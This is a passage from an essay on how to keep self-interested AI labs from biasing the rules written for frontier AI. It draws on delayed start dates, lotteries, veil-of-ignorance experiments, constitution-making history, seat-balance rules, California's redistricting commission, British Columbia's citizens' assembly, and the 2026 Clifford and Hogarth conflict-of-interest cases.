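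Brennan and Buchanan also recommended long-lasting rules, but Vermeule doubts that duration works on people who care more about the near future. The model shows why. Suppose today's leading lab puts its chance of leading at 0.9 in the first year and 0.5 in every later year. Rule L is then worth 2.3 more to it than rule G in the first year and 0.5 less in each later year. If the lab cares equally about every year, five later years are enough to make it prefer G. If it values each year at only 80 per cent of the year before, the later losses total no more than 2.0 even if the rule lasts for ever, so it will still choose L.

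A lasting rule can also fail to restrain its drafters. They may word it so narrowly that it never applies to them again. Vermeule's example is *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 US presidential election. The Supreme Court limited its reasoning in that case to the circumstances before it. Drafters may also expect later officials to reinterpret the rule however they like, in which case restraint now would not protect them later. Discretionary words such as "reasonable" make this easier. Lasting rules also go out of date quickly in AI. A testing method that suits today's models may miss the main dangers of models released two years later.

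A delayed start deals with the lab's impatience by removing the first year from the calculation. The odds are even in every remaining year, and G is better than L in all of them, however little the lab cares about the future. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Members who expect to lose their seats would have the most reason to vote for an immediate rise, but they have the least reason to vote for a delayed one, because the money may go to the rivals who replace them.

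While a new rule is delayed, the old rules, or none, apply. Vermeule imagines a ten-year delay on all legislation, which would make legislators much more impartial but leave the country with laws written by people who knew nothing of the past decade. Labs would need a far shorter delay, since their ranking changes so often. But this rapid change also makes each month of delay more dangerous. If the lead keeps changing about every seven weeks, three or four new leading models will appear during a six-month delay.

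A rule-writing body could limit this danger by delaying only the clauses that affect labs differently. Incident reporting could start at once, because every lab has similar duties under it, while a fast-track certification for the top-scoring model could wait a year. New York's RAISE Act already takes effect about a year after it was signed. A delay of that length makes it hard to predict which lab will lead, though it is still clear which companies will be large.

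Sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, tend to make it easier to predict whom the rule will favour. If the rule in the model expires after one year, today's leader need only consider the year in which it expects to lead, so it chooses L. But a sunset clause is attractive in a field that changes within months, because it forces lawmakers to reconsider outdated tests and limits the damage from a biased rule. Drafters could keep much of the uncertainty about whom the rule will favour, and much of the benefit of a sunset clause, by having the rule start in a year and expire two years after that.

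Expiry also gives both labs a reason to block renewal, because if nothing replaces the rule, the result is Z, which both prefer to G. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the old rule in force until they adopt a new one. Any new terms should also start after a delay, because otherwise the lab that leads at renewal will press for terms that suit it.

Random allocation creates uncertainty without delay. If a lottery decided which lab would design the tests under rule L, each lab would have a one-in-two chance of being chosen. It would expect 6 from L and 6.5 from G, so it would prefer G. Vermeule notes that courts use chance to select jury pools and panels of judges, but that US constitutional law hardly uses it. To explain this, he cites the philosopher Jon Elster's view that people dislike admitting the limits of reason.

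A lottery cannot decide who builds the best model, so it works only for roles that a rule-writing body can assign, such as evaluating a particular lab. It can also match people poorly to tasks. It might give a team that specialises in biological risks a model whose main danger is hacking, or send the only available team to a weak model while a far more capable one reaches the market. Ranking the models by risk first, then drawing lots among equally qualified teams, would avoid the worst mismatches.

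All these devices share two further drawbacks. First, the less drafters can foresee, the less they know about whether a rule will work, which is a serious problem where good information is already scarce. Second, Vermeule argues that people who can't expect to benefit from their decisions tend to make fewer of them. He thinks this helps explain why the US Constitution applies such devices mainly to Congress, which its framers wanted to restrain, and hardly at all to the president, whom they wanted to be active. Where no rules exist yet, as with federal law on frontier AI, drafters who fail to act leave the public with rule Z.

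### Experiments with people behind a veil

In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. They had small groups of students agree on a principle for distributing income before a random draw determined each member's pay. They found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and otherwise raising the average, a compromise between Rawls and Harsanyi.

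Later studies asked people only to imagine not knowing who they would be. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reported seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used a dilemma in which pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, which would give them a 5-in-6 chance of living if someone pushed the man and a 1-in-6 chance if nobody did. They then considered the original dilemma, and approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise. There were similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and a question about how to program driverless cars.

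The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's situations, either of which might have caused the shift. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes how one of the earlier experiments, with 735 participants, tested this. A car could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger, which made them equally likely to be anyone involved. A comparison group did the same kind of sum with a 9-in-10 chance of being the passenger. The veil group was afterwards more willing than the comparison group to have cars save the nine, so the equal chances seem to have mattered, not just the arithmetic.

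Most of the dilemmas can't distinguish between Harsanyi's view and Rawls's, although these results might seem to support Harsanyi. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whether or not the man falls, so the worst outcome is the same and Rawls's maximin rule gives no answer.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies by a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, which recruited 2,508 people and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, although the other three members were actually computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the best fields. One group chose before learning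 which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the control group, but the study had only 209 people and the margin of error ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The ratios in two larger studies were 2.6 and 2.2, which are probably better guides. The effect also appeared in a fourth study, in which participants knew they were playing with programs. It was not statistically significant in the fifth, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their results only as charts. A rule-writing body using such an exercise would therefore have to explain in words what each option does for whom.

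The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept their choice even though it would now cost them money, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. The comparison is not entirely fair to the control group, because its members knew they had a poor field when they first chose to help people with poor fields, so many of them may have had only a selfish reason. The second choice was also hypothetical.

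*Human pursuance of equality hinges on mental processes* reports that political theorists tend to explain people's preference for equality behind a veil by fairness, and economists by the fear of ending up at the bottom. In the first study by Weidinger and colleagues, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5 per cent. This gap probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and people who have just chosen to help the worst-off are likely to call their choice fair. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and her co-author Iason Gabriel called the work a proof of concept with a fairly small British sample and wrote that the principles for AI would still have to be settled democratically.

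Drafters already know whom they represent. The nearest evidence for their situation comes from a 2021 study by Huang and colleagues, whose participants knew their own age. They had to say whether a doctor could give a hospital's last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Before answering, the veil-of-ignorance group imagined having an equal chance of being either patient.

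Without that exercise, 33 per cent of participants aged 60 or over found it acceptable to favour the younger patient, compared with 66 per cent of those aged 18 to 30. Among those who did it, the figure was 62 per cent in both age groups. The older participants' self-serving bias seemed to disappear, but only 37 of them did the exercise, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. When the researchers included people who had failed a comprehension check, the older group's figure fell to 55 per cent.

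A rule-writing body could easily try a similar exercise. Before a debate on incident reporting, each delegate might say which rule they would want if they were equally likely to be the largest lab, a start-up, a hospital that uses the model or a patient whose records it could leak. This would include the outsiders whom the veil of uncertainty leaves out, so a delegate who took the exercise seriously would have to count the 20 that outsiders lose under rule Z. But a lab's delegate can do the exercise sincerely and still vote as the lab instructs. The participants in these experiments had little or no money at stake, and they didn't have to explain their answers to an employer.

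## What constitution-making shows about self-interested drafters

People who write constitutions have far more at stake than participants in an experiment. They usually have to live under the rules they write, and many hope to hold office under them. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) counts 806 national constitutions between 1789 and 2005. Constituent assemblies, which meet specially to write a constitution, produced some of these, and ordinary legislatures and executives produced others.

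### What moves the drafters

*Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) divides the motives of constitution-writers into interest, passion and reason. Reason here is an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights. Passion includes sudden emotions such as fear, lasting ones such as ethnic prejudice, and vanity, which leads people to defend a position because they have already taken it in public.

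Interest can belong to a person, a group or an institution. Elster considers personal interest the least important of these, though he gives some blatant examples. The 1992 Czech constitution required parliament's consent before any of its members could be prosecuted for anything, which in effect spared them traffic fines. Group interest matters more, especially in electoral law, where large parties usually want single-member districts and small parties want proportional representation. A body acts on institutional interest when it writes itself a large role. The parliaments that drafted the Polish constitution of 1921 and the French one of 1946 did this at the expense of the executive.

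Drafters seldom admit to self-interest. A large party says that the country needs stable government, and a small one says that parliament should represent everybody. Elster thinks some appeals to the public good are sincere, because nobody would gain by making them if nobody ever cared about it. He cites Václav Havel, whose movement could have swept Czechoslovakia's first elections after the fall of communism under a majority system. Havel chose proportional representation so that every political tendency, including the Communists, would have seats.

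Even an insincere appeal to principle can limit what a drafter asks for, because listeners become suspicious when a principle fits the speaker's interest too neatly. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Oliver Ellsworth, who owned federal debt but no state debt, argued that the new government should take over only federal debts. Elster suggests in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* that Ellsworth might have felt obliged to include state debts if he had been speaking in front of an audience.

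Drafters can also bargain instead of appealing to principle. *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* explains that Elster judges arguments by whether they are valid, and threats and promises by whether they are credible. The Philadelphia delegates both argued and bargained. On 30 June 1787 Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Five days later Gouverneur Morris replied that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would. Both sides later rephrased their threats as warnings, which predict events outside the speaker's control.

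Elster's advice to designers became more modest over time. In 1995 he wanted procedures that favoured reason over interest and passion. He later accepted that passion can help people overcome their interests, and that an appeal to self-interest may be legitimate if others can make one too. His 2013 book, *Securities Against Misrule*, argues for removing obstacles to good decisions without specifying what the decisions should achieve. *Jon Elster's Securities against Misrule* (Austen-Smith, 2015) contrasts this with the usual economic approach, which starts from a goal and looks for incentives that stop people from misrepresenting what they want.

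### Closed doors in Philadelphia, open galleries in Paris

Elster's two main cases are the Philadelphia convention and the French assembly of 1789–91, which sat first at Versailles and then in Paris.

| | Philadelphia, 1787 | Paris, 1789–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 55 members | About 1,200 members |
| Debates | Secret | Public, with newspaper reports |
| Votes | One per state | One per member |
| Other duties | None | Ordinary legislation and, increasingly, executive business |
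| Approval | Specially elected conventions in the states | The King, who claimed a veto |
| Drafters' later careers | No bar on office | No seat in the next legislature |

The Philadelphia delegates decided at the outset to meet in secret because they feared their own vanity. James Madison later said that in a closed session "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he had stopped believing them. Madison was defending his own convention, but Elster confirms that delegates did change their minds there. In more than 20,000 pages of French records, Elster found no member who publicly changed his mind, though he says he may have missed some.

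Most speakers in Paris read out prepared texts for the galleries and the next day's newspapers, so they hardly answered one another. Radical members insisted on roll-call votes, which let them circulate their opponents' names around the city. According to Elster, the fear this caused led many members to vote against their convictions and did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Publicity could also discredit a sound argument because of who made it. The Abbé Sieyès, a clergyman, lost much of his prestige by opposing the abolition of the tithe, a tax that supported the Church, although Elster thinks his arguments were perfectly valid.

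Secrecy made it easier for the Philadelphia delegates to bargain over their interests, since they had less need to present a demand as good for the country. The small states won equal representation in the Senate by threatening to leave. The slave states made the same threat to get protection for slavery, and the final text counted three-fifths of the enslaved population towards a state's seats in the House of Representatives and prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Elster blames this bargain for "massive and durable injustices". Public debate might not have prevented it, because many southern voters would probably have applauded the same threats.

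Publicity also had benefits. On the night of 4 August 1789, with peasants attacking castles in the countryside, the French assembly voted to abolish feudal privileges. Fear and spite both contributed. When a bishop proposed ending the nobles' exclusive hunting rights, a duke told his neighbours that he would take away the bishop's tithe in return, and proposed abolishing it with compensation. Elster concedes that the members might not have broken so cleanly with the past if they had met in private.

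The comparison cannot isolate the effect of secrecy, because the assemblies differed in many other ways. A body of 1,200 would have struggled to hold a real discussion even in private, and the Philadelphia delegates had neither royal troops nor an armed crowd nearby. Still, Elster proposes a sensible compromise in which committees debate in private and the full assembly debates in public, roughly as in Spain in 1978. He later compared the process to an hourglass, with wide public involvement at the start and at ratification and a narrow, private drafting stage in between. Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, disagrees and defends open proceedings even where they make the discussion worse.

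### Barring drafters from office

On 16 May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre proposed that no member of the French assembly should be eligible for the next legislature, and the members agreed unanimously. They would therefore not hold the powers they were giving to legislators. Some were sincere, but Elster thinks many were probably afraid of looking selfish. Their motives matter little to the result, since the rule bound every member.

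The ban on drafters serving in the next legislature left it inexperienced. When it met in October 1791, none of its members had helped write the constitution they had to operate. The monarchy and the constitution both fell the following August. The legislature's inexperience may have contributed, but the King had already tried to flee the country and France had gone to war, so the ban was hardly the main cause.

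The Philadelphia convention had no such ban, and Washington and Madison both took office under the Constitution they had helped write. Benjamin Franklin proposed a milder restraint. He noted that several of the younger delegates would probably become senators, so he moved that senators receive no salary. That way, nobody could accuse the delegates of creating offices for themselves. His motion failed by six votes to five. It would have reduced the financial gain from office but favoured candidates rich enough to serve unpaid.

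Thailand barred the drafters of its 1997 constitution from office for a period. Ginsburg and colleagues report that electoral corruption returned anyway and that a coup ended the constitution in 2006. A ban on drafters can remove their own hopes of office, but it cannot restrain later politicians. It also does little about group interest, because a drafter who cannot stand for election can still write rules that help their party.

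### Who approves the text

Elster distinguishes between upstream constraints, which come from the people who convene an assembly, and downstream constraints, which come from the people who must approve its text. In 1787 Congress told the Philadelphia delegates to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution instead. They also decided to submit it to state conventions rather than state legislatures, and to require the approval of nine states rather than all thirteen.

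The Constitution took powers away from the states, so state legislators had an institutional interest in rejecting it. Delegates to special ratifying conventions had less to lose, and the public could debate the text while choosing them. Through that debate, critics of the Constitution won the Bill of Rights as a condition of approval. Separate ratification gave outsiders a way to correct an omission by the drafters.

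But the drafters had also chosen who would judge their text and lowered the number of votes it needed. They could defend the lower threshold on principle, since under the old rule a single state could have blocked any reform, but it also made their text much more likely to pass. People who write a text should therefore not set the terms of its approval unless someone else agrees to those terms.

Ratification doesn't help much if the ratifier is the party the text is supposed to restrain. Louis XVI claimed a veto over the French constitution and was certain to use it unless the constitution gave him a veto over later laws. The assembly gave him only the power to delay them. He accepted the text in September 1791, when he was in no position to refuse.

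### Did the American framers write for their own pockets?

The historian Charles Beard argued in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913) that the Philadelphia delegates wrote the Constitution largely to protect their own kind of wealth. Many held government debt that had lost much of its value because the central government could not raise enough money to repay it. A stronger government could collect taxes and pay its creditors, but small farmers and debtors had more to fear from it.

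Robert Brown objected in 1956 that Beard had relied on Treasury records from after the convention, which could not show what the delegates owned in 1787. Two years later Forrest McDonald published a detailed study of what the delegates and the members of the ratifying conventions owned, and found that they had not divided as Beard's theory predicted. In 1995 Elster wrote that few people would still defend Beard's thesis. But he also quotes McDonald's view that four delegates, Ellsworth among them, were "obviously working ardently" for their own investments.

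In the 1980s the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt reopened the question with statistical methods. The convention recorded votes only by state, so they used estimates of how each delegate voted on sixteen questions, based on notes of the debates and other records. They then tested whether a delegate's property, such as slaves or public debt, and his constituents' economic interests helped predict his votes after controlling for other differences between delegates. They ran similar tests on the state ratifying conventions.

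Both kinds of interest helped predict some votes. Slaveholding delegates in Philadelphia tended to be less willing to strengthen the central government at the states' expense, and owners of public debt were more likely to vote for ratification. Ginsburg and colleagues say the results give "some support" to the idea that the participants acted from economic self-interest, which is a more modest claim than Beard's. Similarly, a lab delegate's stake would probably make certain votes more likely without deciding all of them.

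The method has limits. The sample was small, and any error in estimating a delegate's vote carries over into the results. A planter usually represented other planters, so his own interest is hard to separate from his duty to his voters. A delegate might also have bought government debt because he already believed in a strong government. At least one delegate, Gouverneur Morris, said he had avoided buying public debt so that he could argue for repaying it "with more propriety".

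### Legislatures that write their own constitutions

Elster's firmest recommendation is that ordinary legislatures should not write constitutions or play a central part in ratifying them. He expects legislators to give their own institution too much power, and the harm would last because a bare majority can often adopt a constitution that later takes a much larger majority to amend. Legislatures also have other duties. The French assembly constantly interrupted its work on the constitution to deal with laws and emergencies, while the Philadelphia convention had a single task.

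He found partial support in eastern Europe after 1989, where every constituent assembly he studied also served as the legislature. Most created weak presidents and gave parliament wide powers to amend the constitution. Single-chamber assemblies in Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria created single-chamber parliaments. But institutional interest does not explain why most of these assemblies also created strong constitutional courts that could strike down their laws, since no such court had taken part in the drafting.

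Ginsburg and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They listed 21 powers that a constitution might give parliament, such as a power over the executive, and calculated the share that each text included.

| Who led the process | Constitutions | Average share of the 21 powers |
|---|---|---|
| A special constituent assembly | 103 | 0.38 |
| A special assembly that then became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
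| An ordinary legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| The executive | 84 | 0.30 |
| Others | 20 | 0.20 |

Constitutions written by legislatures gave parliament no more power than those written by special assemblies. Those written in executive-led processes gave it significantly less, as we would expect if drafters favored their own institutions. Both results held when the researchers allowed for changes over time.

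Countries that already favoured strong parliaments might have been more likely to let parliament write the constitution. That would have made legislatures look more self-serving than they were, yet no difference appeared, so the researchers regard the result as rather strong evidence that legislators did not favour their own institution. But they add that members of special assemblies may expect to enter parliament later, in which case both groups could be equally self-interested. The index also covers only formal powers, so it would not detect an electoral law that favoured the drafters' own parties.

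Another reply to Elster comes from his own work. Members of a special assembly soon disperse, so they have less reason to keep their promises to one another. In Philadelphia the large states accepted equal representation in the Senate in exchange for denying it any power to initiate or amend bills on taxing and spending, but the convention later restored the power to amend. Legislators who broke such a deal would face retaliation in the next vote. A special assembly may therefore be less self-interested as an institution but worse at making compromises that last.

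Research on other parts of the process is just as inconclusive. Ginsburg and colleagues found that constitutions approved by referendum were more likely to contain almost every category of right. They warn that an earlier agreement among a country's leaders to become more democratic could have produced both the referendum and the rights. In Uganda, citizens who took part in making the constitution were no more likely than others to support it. Elster himself calls the historical evidence "mostly anecdotal", useful for suggesting what might be at work but not for predicting a procedure's overall effect.

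### How far the comparison with AI rules holds

**Ratification.** Binding AI laws already go through legislatures that represent people outside the industry. A voluntary code does not bind a lab until the lab signs it, so each lab has a veto over its own obligations, much like the veto Louis XVI claimed. The drafters therefore have to write something the labs will accept, even if no lab takes part in the drafting. This pressure is weaker when a binding law backs the code, as the AI Act does in the EU, because a lab that refuses to sign still has legal duties.

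Delaware and the slave states got their way by threatening to leave, because the other states wanted them in the union. A large lab has similar power over a voluntary scheme, which would mean little without it, while a start-up's refusal would hardly matter. Under a binding law, a lab can still threaten to keep its models out of the country. Elster distinguishes such threats from warnings. A lab makes a threat when it says it will withdraw its own product, and gives a warning when it predicts that the rule will drive small developers abroad. The rule-writing body can check that prediction with those developers.

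Constitutions are supposed to last indefinitely, and most are hard to amend. AI rules need revision far more often, so a biased clause should be easier to remove. But frequent revision also weakens the veil of uncertainty, and it means the same few companies negotiate repeatedly. They can punish one another for broken promises, so a deal between labs to support each other's favourite clauses would be more likely to hold than the one between the states in Philadelphia. Banning people from serving twice would disrupt such deals, but each new round would lose people with scarce technical knowledge, as the French legislature lost its experienced members in 1791.

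Constitutional theorists worry mainly about rulers who write themselves too much power over everyone else. When labs help write AI rules, the people bound by the rules have too much influence and the people the rules should protect have too little. The closest parallel in Elster's account is therefore a legislature or president writing the limits on its own power. Philadelphia also shows what can happen to people with no delegate. Enslaved people had far more at stake in the bargain over slavery than any state did, but neither side needed their consent. Users, patients and residents of countries without a lab are in a much less desperate position, but two labs and a government could likewise settle a dispute at their expense.

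## Choosing, balancing and disqualifying the drafters

A rule-writing body can protect people who have no delegate by giving them seats, or by limiting how many seats the labs may hold. It can also look for drafters without a stake, or require drafters who have a stake to give it up.

### Limits on each group's share of the seats

A balance rule limits the share of seats or votes that one category of interest may hold. The best-known one in American standard-setting comes from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025), which accredits the private bodies that write national standards. Under this rule, no category should make up more than a third of a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority of a committee writing any other kind. Each standards developer must consider at least three categories: producers, users and people with a general interest. It can add others, such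 as labour, insurers and the directly affected public.

This limit is flexible. ANSI calls the one-third figure the "historical" criterion and can approve a different formula. A committee that lacks balance only has to try to recruit the missing members, and nobody has to test whether one interest dominated the work unless an affected party complains in writing. AARST (2026), which writes US standards on radon, a radioactive gas, repeats the one-third limit for its committees but, like ANSI, uses "should" rather than "must".

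A one-third share matters because ANSI's example of consensus is approval by two-thirds of those voting. On a committee of 12 where everyone votes, eight votes are enough to adopt a text. If the labs hold four seats, the other eight members can adopt a text over their objections. With a fifth vote, the labs could block any text.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets a looser test for committees that advise US federal agencies. Their membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", but the Act sets no numbers. In 1989 the consumer group Public Citizen challenged a food safety committee that included people from the food industry and no consumer advocates. One of the three appeal judges thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought the Act gave courts no standard to apply, and the third would have ruled for Public Citizen. The challenge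 failed, and agencies learned that courts were unlikely to enforce a vague balance rule against them.

### How labels can defeat a balance rule

A numerical limit is easier to enforce, but it only works if every member is in the right category. ANSI says standards developers should typically classify consultants by the interests of their employer or sponsor, and it defines a sponsor as an organisation that pays specifically for someone to take part in the standards work. A consultant whom a lab pays to attend therefore counts as a producer. But one who earns most of her income from labs and attends at her own expense might still count as a general-interest member.

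An academic with a research grant from a lab could do the same, because the grant pays for research and not for committee work. ANSI does require members to disclose funding from other organisations so that the standards developer can decide whether it changes their category, but the result depends largely on how strict the developer wants to be. On the 12-seat committee, an academic who sits as a general-interest member and votes with the four lab employees gives the labs a fifth vote, although the official count is still four.

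Companies can also fit several categories at once. Google builds frontier models, uses them in its own products and rents out computing power. If a committee had separate categories for closed labs, open-weight developers and cloud providers, and each took a third of the seats, technology companies would hold every seat without breaking the limit. ANSI forbids standards developers to create categories for the purpose of avoiding balance, but that purpose is hard to prove when the categories are plausible, as they are here because the groups do have different interests.

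Some members of federal advisory committees serve as temporary government employees who give their own expert judgement, and officials must review their conflicts of interest. Others serve as representatives who openly speak for a group and don't go through that review. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies wanted independent advice from experts but had appointed them as representatives, so nobody had checked them for conflicts.

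A stricter standards developer could ask each member to disclose several years of income, grants, shares and free computing, and classify members by their largest source of support. This would exclude the consultant and the academic from the general-interest seats, but it might also leave those seats nearly empty, since so many people who understand frontier models depend on a lab for something.

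### Screening, strikes and a lottery in California

California has tried to find drafters with little stake in the outcome and then choose some of them at random. State legislators used to draw their own districts, so they could decide which voters to include. A 2008 ballot measure gave the job of drawing state districts to a Citizens Redistricting Commission that forms once a decade, and a 2010 measure added congressional districts.

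| Step | Who acts | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for conflicts | The State Auditor | Eligible applicants (more than 20,000 people applied for the 2020 commission) |
| Choosing the best qualified | Three state auditors: a Democrat, a Republican and one from neither party | 60 people: 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 from neither party |
| Strikes | Four party leaders in the legislature, who may each remove two people from each group of 20 | At least 36 people, with at least 12 in each group |
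| Random draw | The State Auditor | The first eight commissioners: three Democrats, three Republicans and two others |
| Filling the last six seats | The first eight commissioners | 14 commissioners: five Democrats, five Republicans and four others |

The screening excludes anyone who, in the past ten years, has run for state or federal office, worked for a party or campaign, lobbied, or given a candidate $2,000 or more in a year. Most of these exclusions also cover close relatives. Applicants must have been registered with the same party, or with no party, for five years.

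Strikes let party leaders remove people they suspect of bias, but the two leaders of one party can remove only four from each group of 20. The lottery makes planting a loyalist unreliable, because if 12 Democrats remain, each has a one-in-four chance of being among the three drawn. A small draw can also produce an unbalanced group, so the first eight commissioners choose the last six for their skills and to reflect the state's diversity. The choice needs five votes, including votes from at least two Democrats, two Republicans and one commissioner from neither party.

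A final map needs nine votes, including at least three from each party and three from the independents, so neither party can pass one with only the independents' support. Commissioners may not hold elected office in California for ten years after their appointment, which removes the temptation to draw themselves a safe district.

Choosing commissioners carefully does not control what they hear from witnesses. In 2011 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Democrats had arranged for people to testify on behalf of supposed community groups while hiding their links to the party. The party's state chairman denied it. Labs or their opponents could use the same tactic on an AI rule-writing body by secretly funding witnesses, even if its members were carefully chosen.

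The commission also lost control of its congressional map. In August 2025 Texas redrew its map, at President Trump's urging, to win Republicans up to five more seats. California's legislature responded with a map intended to win Democrats about as many, and about 64 per cent of voters approved it as Proposition 50 in November 2025. The new map replaced the commission's for the elections of 2026, 2028 and 2030. The commission kept its state legislative maps and is due to draw the congressional districts again after the 2030 census.

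The commissioners had done their job reasonably well. Supporters of Proposition 50 argued that California would lose out by keeping an impartial map while Texas had a partisan one, and a large majority of voters agreed, even though the people who wrote the replacement map had an obvious interest in it. A country might likewise abandon a well-drafted AI rule if it thought a rival was gaining from having none.

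### A citizens' assembly in British Columbia

British Columbia relied much more on chance. In the 2001 election the Liberal Party won 77 of 79 seats with about 58 per cent of the vote, so its legislators had good reason to like the existing voting system. The Liberal government still created a Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, which met in 2004 and could recommend a new system.

Staff invited randomly selected voters, then drew one man and one woman from each of the 79 districts among those willing to serve. Two Indigenous members were added, for a total of 160 plus a chair. Politicians and party officials could not join. The members spent the first months learning how voting systems work, held 50 public hearings, and deliberated in the autumn. In October they voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members.

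The government had promised a referendum but required the proposal to win 60 per cent of the provincial vote and a majority in at least 60 per cent of the districts. In May 2005 it won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7 per cent of the vote, so it failed. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 per cent.

Politicians had kept out of the drafting, but they set the terms of approval, which decided the result, though a higher bar for changing an electoral system is easy to defend. The assembly seems to have earned trust. In surveys, Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues found that voters who knew about it were more likely to support its proposal, though people who follow such news may differ from other voters in many ways.

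The invited voters could decline, so even this assembly over-represented people with time and an interest in politics. A more serious problem for frontier AI is that its members needed months of teaching, even though many independent academics understood the subject and it hardly changed in that time. A similar assembly would be poorly qualified to decide how many hours of testing a new model needs. It would be better suited to deciding how long a delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, or to choosing between sets of principles, as in Frazier's proposal for a panel of 100 citizens.

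### Recusal and the Clifford case

Most bodies that write technical rules will want some members from the industry or close to it, and will have to deal with those members' conflicts of interest one person at a time. The mildest remedy is recusal, where a member withdraws from a decision they have a stake in. A 2026 British case raised the question of when recusal is enough, though it involved a research funder rather than a rule-writing body.

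Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's AI action plan. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. On 2 September 2026 it was reported that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to keep the ARIA chair, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

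The government had already approved this. Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information from his ARIA role to the company's advantage. MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* reported that Anthropic also pointed to his recusal when it defended the appointment.

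Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that the arrangement created a "clear conflict of interest", because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now have to compete with a superbly connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. Recusal could not have answered that complaint, because Clifford would take his contacts and knowledge to Anthropic whether or not he recused himself.

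On 6 September, Matt Clifford decided to resign as chair of ARIA. He announced it the next day, saying that he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026) notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and that the known facts fit both accounts. On the day of the announcement, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked the government, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), to publish its assessment and explain the criteria behind it.

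Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and McDonald's letter lists stricter safeguards for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. Clifford had to withdraw from decisions that could affect the wider AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic "a disproportionate benefit".

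Because of the word "disproportionate", a decision that helped Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally would not clearly require Clifford to withdraw. This may not matter much for a research funder, but on a rule-writing body the same wording would not cover any clause that favours all the large labs together.

McDonald did not say when recusal stops being enough. A sensible test would be how much of a body's work the member's stake affects. ARIA also funds neurotechnology and climate science, so Clifford could have sat out every AI item and still done part of his job. A lab executive on a committee that writes only frontier AI rules would have to sit out nearly every meeting, so it would make more sense to give the seat to someone else.

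### Divestment and cooling-off periods

Divestment removes a financial stake. Ian Hogarth, an investor, held shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies when he became chair of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute in June 2023. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their price on the date he took the job rather than the day of sale. He also arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in a fourth company, Stability AI.

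Fixing the price this way matters because shares can take months to sell. If Hogarth had received the later price, he could have profited from any institute decision that raised it. The condition was expensive, given how far Anthropic's value has risen since. Many candidates would presumably refuse it, especially early investors, who often invested because they understood the technology.

Hogarth kept his job at the venture capital firm Plural, where he agreed to stay out of decisions about companies within the institute's remit. Clifford had accepted similar terms as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* shows that he could not make new AI investments and had to try to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company. For ten weeks after leaving, he also had to stay out of investment decisions at the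 venture capital firm he had co-founded. These terms dealt with investments he already had, so they did little to address the prospect of a future job at a lab.

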